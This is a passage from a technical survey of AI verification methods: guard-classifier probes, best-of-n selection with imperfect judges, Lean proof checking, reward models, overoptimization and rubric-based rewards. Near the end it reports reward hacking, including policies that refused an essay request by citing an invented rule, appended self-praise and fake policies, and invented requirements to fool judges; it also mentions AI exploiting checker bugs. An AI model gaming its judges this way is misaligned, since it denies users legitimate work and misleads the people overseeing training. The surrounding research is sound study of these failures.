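Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train two small probes on a classifier's internal activations to predict when its verdict conflicts with the policy of the company using it. One probe checks "safe" verdicts, where an error lets harm through, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts, where an error blocks something harmless. If a verdict's estimated chance of being right is below 50%, the software reverses it. Averaging the probes' error estimates also gives a running estimate of the error rate.

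Sandoval and Topcu tried this with three open classifiers on two datasets. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations, and the largest rise was from 78.7% to 92.0%. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. In three combinations, they also increased the share of safe items blocked, by up to seven percentage points. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels for training and scoring. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same verdicts against human labels, agreement rose in three combinations, fell in two and changed little in the sixth. In the five where it rose or fell, it moved towards GPT-5-Nano's rate of agreement with people, 92% on one dataset and 93% on the other.

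To simulate change, they gradually added a category of harm that the probes had never seen, up to 30% of traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. That is too late for rare dangers, which could grow a hundredfold from one in 10,000 requests and still make up only 1% of traffic. After an alarm, labelling some recent items and retraining the probes restored the earlier performance within the set budget in 79 of 100 cases. The other cases required retraining the classifier itself.

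### Naming the rule as well as the verdict

Users can contest a block only if they know about it. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after criticism from researchers. According to Tech Jack Solutions, software that uses the model now receives a code when a classifier blocks a request.

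Even users who know about a block cannot tell from the word "unsafe" whether the classifier misinterpreted a word or applied a rule they didn't know. Similarly, a list of 5,000 unexplained refusals does not show the company which part of its policy needs work.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that returns a verdict along with the main policy category that the request falls under, its confidence in that category and any other categories that apply. A company can then automatically block a request that the guard confidently labels as cyber abuse, but send a less certain case about medical or legal advice to a stronger classifier or a person. The company can also count errors by category. The guard chooses from 75 combined labels, so its answer is still a verdict rather than free text.

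HaloGuard is a guard model that anyone can download and run. Earlier open guards include LlamaGuard, which introduced the approach in 2023, and Qwen3Guard, which adds a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". HaloGuard checks requests but not answers. Its developers adapted Anthropic's method to a much broader policy with 2,940 subcategories, from weapons to copyright. For each harmful subcategory, they generated pairs of requests that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in purpose. For example, a request for help with arson is paired with one about investigating fires. Harmless examples close to a forbidden topic make up 48% of the 1.26 million training records, a larger share than the harmful examples.

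The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven public tests. Its average F1 was higher than that of open guards up to 30 times its size. A larger version wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless requests. The developers reviewed the apparent misses and concluded that most were mistakes in the tests' labels, although an outside review would be stronger evidence. At the smaller model's rate, a million harmless requests would produce 43,000 false alarms, but ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer because the tests include many deliberately borderline requests.

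A category identifies the rule to check but not the words that led to the verdict, and it can be wrong even when the verdict is right. To decide an appeal, a reviewer still needs to read the conversation and the written policy. In the earlier example, with a false positive rate of 0.05%, reviewers would have to read up to 500 harmless conversations for every million requests.

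## Choosing the best of many candidates

Guard classifiers use verdicts to block answers, but software can also use verdicts to choose among answers. In best-of-n selection, a generator (usually a language model) writes n answers to the same question, a verifier gives each one a yes/no verdict or a score, and software keeps the best-rated answer. Selection alone doesn't change the generator, though developers can also train a model on the selected answers.

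### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that is right only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts. If a perfect verifier picks out that answer, a weak model can match a much stronger one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70B version on some mathematics problems this way.

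The formula assumes that p is the same for every question. If a model always solves 5% of questions and never solves the rest, its average p is also 0.05, but 50 attempts solve no more questions than one does. Real models fall in between. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) recounts that earlier that year, Brown and colleagues found that the share of tasks with at least one right solution grew predictably as attempts increased over several orders of magnitude. This raised hopes that developers could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. But the paper warns that for most coding and reasoning tasks, developers have only imperfect verifiers, such as software tests and judges, which accept some wrong solutions.

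Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers (its TPR) and 10% of wrong ones (its FPR), and it checks 50 attempts that each have a 5% chance of being right. On average, it accepts 2.25 of the 2.5 right answers and 4.75 of the 47.5 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 32% of the time. With 500 attempts, it accepts ten times as many of both, so the figure is still 32%. Once there are enough attempts for the verifier to accept something, further attempts don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Reducing the FPR to 1% raises the figure to 83%.

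This calculation also assumes that the verifier errs independently on each attempt. If a generator keeps making the same convincing mistake on one question, the verifier may accept it every time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, though question difficulty may explain part of it.

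For selection, only the ratio of TPR to FPR affects how often an accepted answer is right. A verifier with a TPR of 0.09 and an FPR of 0.001 reaches the same 83% as one with rates of 0.9 and 0.01, although its Youden's J is only 0.089, compared with 0.89. It rejects most right answers, and it accepts an answer about once every 183 attempts on average, instead of once every 18. If attempts are easy to generate, a very strict verifier can be a good choice despite its low J.

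Many verifiers score each candidate answer, and software then picks the one with the highest score. Drawing more candidates has much the same effect as raising the pass mark. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a developer can reach this way depends on how the verifier performs when it accepts almost no answers, and that this performance cannot be predicted from tests with few candidates.

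### Why a judge can score well and choose badly

Open-ended answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, so developers often check a judge by how well its scores correlate with reference scores. In a simple model where the judge's scores and true quality both follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, choosing the highest-scoring candidate achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from perfect selection. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) confirms this in a simulation, where a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the possible gain from 4,096 candidates.

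A real judge with almost the same correlation did much worse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. Three answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the dataset, using the measure

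recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random),

where each Q is the average quality of the answers picked by the judge, at random or by a perfect selector. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21.0%.

Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that gives all four a low score agrees with the reference but doesn't help choose between them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

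Ties were also common. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied, and for 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. The software picked among those at random. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of a random pick is 0.74, barely better than the second-best answer.

A developer who tests a judge on easy cases will not notice these problems. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing between good answers. Recovery was also low, at about 30%, on 512 mathematics problems, where answers were right or wrong rather than matters of taste.

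Asking the judge to compare answers directly can help. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could therefore often tell which answer was better even when it had given both the same score. However, choosing between two answers is easier than choosing between four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

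Comparing lost its advantage over scoring when judges compared all six pairs among four answers. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% of the possible gain by comparing and 79.8% by scoring, while GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% and 26.2%. Comparing also took more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller sample also seems atypical, because GPT-5 recovered 79.8% by scoring here but 21.0% in the main test. The results are still a reason for developers to test the exact kind of choice they need.

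A better judge made more difference. On 500 of the prompts, Landesberg compared five judges that all scored answers one at a time. Recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

### Combining weak verifiers

A developer who lacks one good verifier can try to combine many weak ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 open judges and reward models. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers then compared ways of choosing one answer to each question.

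| Method of selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common final answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Simple averaging achieved almost nothing because it gave good and bad verifiers equal weight, and their success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points. Weaver gives more weight to the accurate ones. The usual way to find those weights is to compare each verifier's verdicts with thousands of labelled answers. Weaver instead estimates them from how often the verifiers agree. If verifiers i and j err independently, the share of answers that both accept is

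π·TPR_i·TPR_j + (1 − π)·FPR_i·FPR_j,

where π is the share of answers that are right. The researchers can count how often both accept without knowing which answers are right. Every pair of verifiers gives a similar equation, and with enough pairs a computer can estimate the error rates of them all. People need to label the answers to only about 1% of the questions, to estimate π.

Verifiers' errors are not fully independent, as Kohli's panel showed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that each added verifier helped less than the last, partly, they think, because verifiers share biases on hard questions. Weighting helped little in Kohli's study but a great deal in Weaver, probably because Weaver's verifiers differed so much in quality.

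Weaver would be further from perfect on open-ended work than the table suggests. Three of the four question sets are multiple choice, so some of the right answers among the 100 must be lucky guesses. Weaver also did poorly on a set of competition problems for which the generator rarely produced a right answer, as expected from the arithmetic above.

Choosing one answer this way takes up to 3,300 verdicts, since each of the 33 verifiers may judge all 100 candidates. The researchers therefore trained a small model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computing for verification. But no verifier could have raised accuracy above 91.9%, because the generator wrote no correct answer to the remaining questions.

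### Stronger generators make less obvious errors

A verifier's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions without an answer key. Each verifier reasoned in writing before judging a solution correct or incorrect. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one (these percentages are its false positive rates, or FPRs). Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend, in general knowledge and logical reasoning as well as mathematics.

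The researchers attribute this to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can easily detect. A strong model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that error, so the solution looks sound.

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and a verifier accepts all its right answers. If the verifier's false positive rate is 0.32, 93% of the accepted answers would be right. If the rate is 0.83, only 83% would be, barely more than the 80% without a verifier. Zhou and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the verifier. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, it reduced the small model Gemma2-9B's gap to the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For the strongest generators, it added ten points at most, little more than a much smaller verifier did.

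Hard problems lead verifiers to make the opposite error and reject right answers. Verifiers often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, so they may reject a right solution when their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifier's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of the wrong rejections they examined on hard problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of right answers rejected in this study rose from 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest.

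The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025. Verifiers have improved since then, and so have the generators whose work they check. A very capable oracle could choose well between solutions by weaker models.

### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematical proof is the strongest case for choosing among candidates by a yes/no verdict, because how convincing an argument looks has no effect on an exact checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked" down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step.

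If Lean's kernel works as intended, its false positive rate (FPR) is 0, so any proof it accepts is right, however rarely the generator succeeds. If one attempt in a million were right, a judge with an FPR of 0.001 would accept about 1,000 wrong proofs for every right one. Lean would accept only right proofs, and about 700,000 attempts would give an even chance of finding one.

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, tested this reliability in November 2026. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. People announce proofs of it every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean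 and came with a four-page note but no conventional paper.

A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to read the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that an independent checking program accepted the whole proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. The next day, the communities of mathematicians and programmers around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

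The checkers settled the matter by accepting a proof that ran to 17 million lines of generated text. A low-bandwidth oracle could not have supplied that proof, and mathematicians would have had no way to check a bare "yes" to the question of whether the hypothesis was true. A checker's acceptance also doesn't explain the proof's new ideas, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that does.

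Armstrong and O'Rourke's worry about free text does not apply to a proof that only software reads, but code can still harm the computer that runs it. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how the blogger isolated Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of the computer before compiling it, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The final checks of the Riemann proof used an exported file that could not run any code hidden in the original.

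Checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one try unless someone asked it to. The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

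### Proving the right statement

Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code. People must still make sure that this statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was fairly easy. The statement in Mathlib amounts to

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2,

for every complex number s. Experts had checked it carefully, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.

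A small slip can change what a formal statement means. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as well-formed but reject any proof of it. A slip that makes a theorem weaker is more dangerous, because the weaker version may well have a valid proof.

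It is not rare for Lean code to prove less than a paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those 290, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

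Some statements are also very long. The one for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the statement was right was that an AI system had proved it, since a badly wrong version would probably have been false.

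Developers who want to use proof checking on ordinary mathematics questions often have a language model write the formal statements, which can introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that recorded 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. They also describe a system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, even though each had passed a proof checker.

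## Reward models and rubric scores in training

Selecting the best of many answers doesn't change the generator, so the developer has to generate a full set of candidates for every new question. Training uses the same kind of score to change the generator, which can then write better answers to questions that no judge has scored. For advice, summaries and other work without an answer key, developers use scores learned from people's choices or have a judge apply a written list of criteria.

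### From a choice between two answers to a score

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has chosen the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(people prefer answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

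where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to a clear explanation and 1.0 to a muddled one. It then predicts that people will choose the clear one with probability σ(1), or 0.73. When someone does, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. When someone chooses the muddled one, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by almost three times as much. These changes balance if people choose the clear explanation 73% of the time, so the gap settles where the predicted probability matches the share of people who choose it.

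Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another, so a score of 2.0 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. The scores also reflect which answers people chose, and those answers may not be true.

### Training on the score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy (the model in training) may exploit the reward model's errors if it learns from the score alone. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model and maximise the average of

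r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is 0 if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely write. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty.

The policy that maximises this total gives each answer a probability proportional to

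π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose a worthless trick answer gets a score of 5, all other answers get 0, and the starting model writes the trick answer once in a million times. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies its weight by e^10, or about 22,000, and the trained policy writes it about 2% of the time. With β = 0.25, the factor is e^20, and the policy writes it more than 99% of the time. A strong penalty keeps such tricks rare, but it also limits how far the policy can move towards good answers that the starting model seldom wrote.

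OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company collected people's comparisons of its models' outputs, turned them into scores, and used the scores as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human raters found InstructGPT's outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's and more likely to follow explicit constraints.

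### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy keeps training on an imperfect score. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised a policy against a small model's score and used the large model's score to measure true quality as training went on.

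The small model's score kept rising. True quality rose at first and then fell, an effect called overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted true quality:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In these curves, α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty strength above. For selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or choosing from about 150 candidates, and the gain is gone by d = 4. The researchers found the selection formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

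The fall in true quality suggests that the reward model consistently overrates some kinds of answer, and that optimising the score produces more of them. Random error cannot easily explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus ordinary random noise, optimising it would still raise true quality, though more slowly, because some of the gain in score would be noise.

Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the peak in true quality, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

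Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. The decline can begin before training has gone through the data once, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) investigates exactly how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 study left open.

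### What a benchmark score predicts

Training a policy just to test a reward model is expensive, so developers usually test the reward model on a fixed set of answers first. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1%.

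Malik and colleagues compared these results with how well reward models perform in their two main uses. To test selection, they had 113 reward models choose from 16 answers to each question in several other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

In one experiment, researchers trained the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped because the researchers had built them from a different model than the policy. They concluded that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

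Other benchmarks have been no better at predicting training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns individual users' preferences, found a rank correlation of at most 0.37 between three benchmarks' rankings and the rankings after training. Newer reward models write out a verdict, sometimes with reasons, instead of returning only a number, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) still measures accuracy and training results separately.

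*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still train a policy poorly. Selection needs only the right order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the reward model scores the answers that the policy writes. Suppose a reward model gives 0.50 and 0.51 to the two answers that a policy usually writes, and −1 to gibberish that it never writes. The order is perfect, but the difference of 0.01 gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

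The researchers measure these differences by the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

The main experiment included a specially built reward model that was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The perfect model still improved true quality much more slowly than the others did. Across all seven sources of reward tested, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the perfect model, which was deliberately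 made unhelpful. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where true quality levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

Variance also depends on the policy, since different policies produce different answers. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

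### A checklist that trained better than it scored

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that scored lower on a benchmark than a leading reward model but gave more consistent results in training. A large Qwen model wrote a list of yes/no questions for each of 130,000 user instructions. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, the list asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete. The same model then graded each answer on each question from 0 to 100. Short programs checked requirements such as whether a certain word appeared. The researchers used the weighted average scores to choose the better answer in each pair, then trained a smaller Qwen model on these pairs with DPO.

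| | Checklist | Skywork reward model | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RewardBench, hard chat questions | 80.7 | 89.9 | – |
| First RewardBench, safety | 71.4 | 93.0 | – |
| First RewardBench, reasoning | 88.5 | 98.1 | – |
| Trained model on IFEval (precise instructions) | 78.6 | 76.0 | 77.3 |
| Trained model on FollowBench (several constraints at once) | 75.3 | 69.5 | 71.4 |
| Trained model on Arena-Hard (general requests) | 54.6 | 55.1 | 51.3 |
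| Trained model on AlpacaEval (general requests) | 36.2 | 44.8 | 33.5 |

Of the methods compared, only the checklist improved the model on all five training benchmarks (the fifth, InFoBench, is not in the table). Skywork did better on general requests but made the model worse at following detailed instructions. The title's claim is therefore too broad, but the checklist was better for the job its questions described.

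Separate questions can also catch errors that an overall score misses. Without a checklist, the large Qwen model gave 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. But the model needed about four days on eight high-end processors to grade all the answers.

### Many small verdicts in medicine

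Rubric rewards apply the same idea within reinforcement learning. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the example of a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first.

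Suppose a policy does the calculation correctly and then recommends the full 780. The table shows how a careful judge and a lenient judge might grade that answer under the study's weights.

| The answer should … | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | No | No |
| Explain why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
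| Show the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Use the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explain that the values show severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Both judges give a dangerous answer partial credit, whereas a single right/wrong mark would give it 0, the same as nonsense. Partial credit may help early in training, when the policy has to learn the formula before it can learn the exception.

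Gunjal and colleagues trained one small Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions, using rubrics that other language models had written from reference answers. Compared with training on a judge's overall mark out of ten, rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% on the GPQA science questions. The best version gave the judge the rubric but let it choose one overall mark. Adding up separate verdicts on the criteria did somewhat worse, so the study supports using written criteria more strongly than scoring each one separately.

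Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a smaller medical test, training on the judge's overall mark gave a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers gave only 32.0%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining right/wrong marks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

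### Wrong verdicts and badly chosen criteria

In the medical experiments, the same small judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in training and in the final tests. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge would also have scored well in the tests. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of exploitation with a panel of three stronger judges from different companies. They trained some policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate open model from OpenAI. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

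With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The panel could also be wrong, but it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

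The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, as with the lenient judge in the table above. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer covered the right topic but not the specific point. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions.

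Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

A better judge cannot make up for badly chosen criteria. The panel compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model before that training. The panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

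The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to errors or things to leave out. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. A bicarbonate answer could meet every criterion in the table, include an invented drug interaction, and still get full marks from a judge that applied the rubric perfectly. The researchers did not test whether adding penalties would solve the problem. HealthBench's criteria also put 76% of their weight on what an answer contains, so some of the gains Gunjal and colleagues reported may reflect longer answers rather than better ones.

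### When the evaluating judge is fooled too

All these studies need a more trustworthy judge to show that the training judge's scores are wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a policy can learn to fool the more trustworthy judge too. They used GPT-OSS-120B as this reference judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. Agreement in the table is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect agreement.

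| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without the reference judge's examples | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

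Agreement on a fixed set of answers was again a poor predictor of the results of training. Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason ended up with high scores from that judge and low scores from the reference judge. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it, which supports the doubts Gao and colleagues raised in 2022.

When the researchers read the answers behind the high scores in the last two rows, they found answers that exploited the judge instead of doing the task. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a model based on the small Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a rule against writing essays. It then added a marker for the end of its answer, an assessment praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. The reference judge kept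 giving such answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against the strategy.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training, which compares answers in the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2. This policy scored 89.6% there, above Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained on comparisons instead of scores, reached 90.8% by inventing extra requirements that only its own answer met. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, and newer judges may detect these tricks.

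A weakness in a judge does harm only if the policy learns to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. An AI auditor given no information about the judge identified all six runs in which a bias was exploited.

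## Right/wrong marks in training reasoning models

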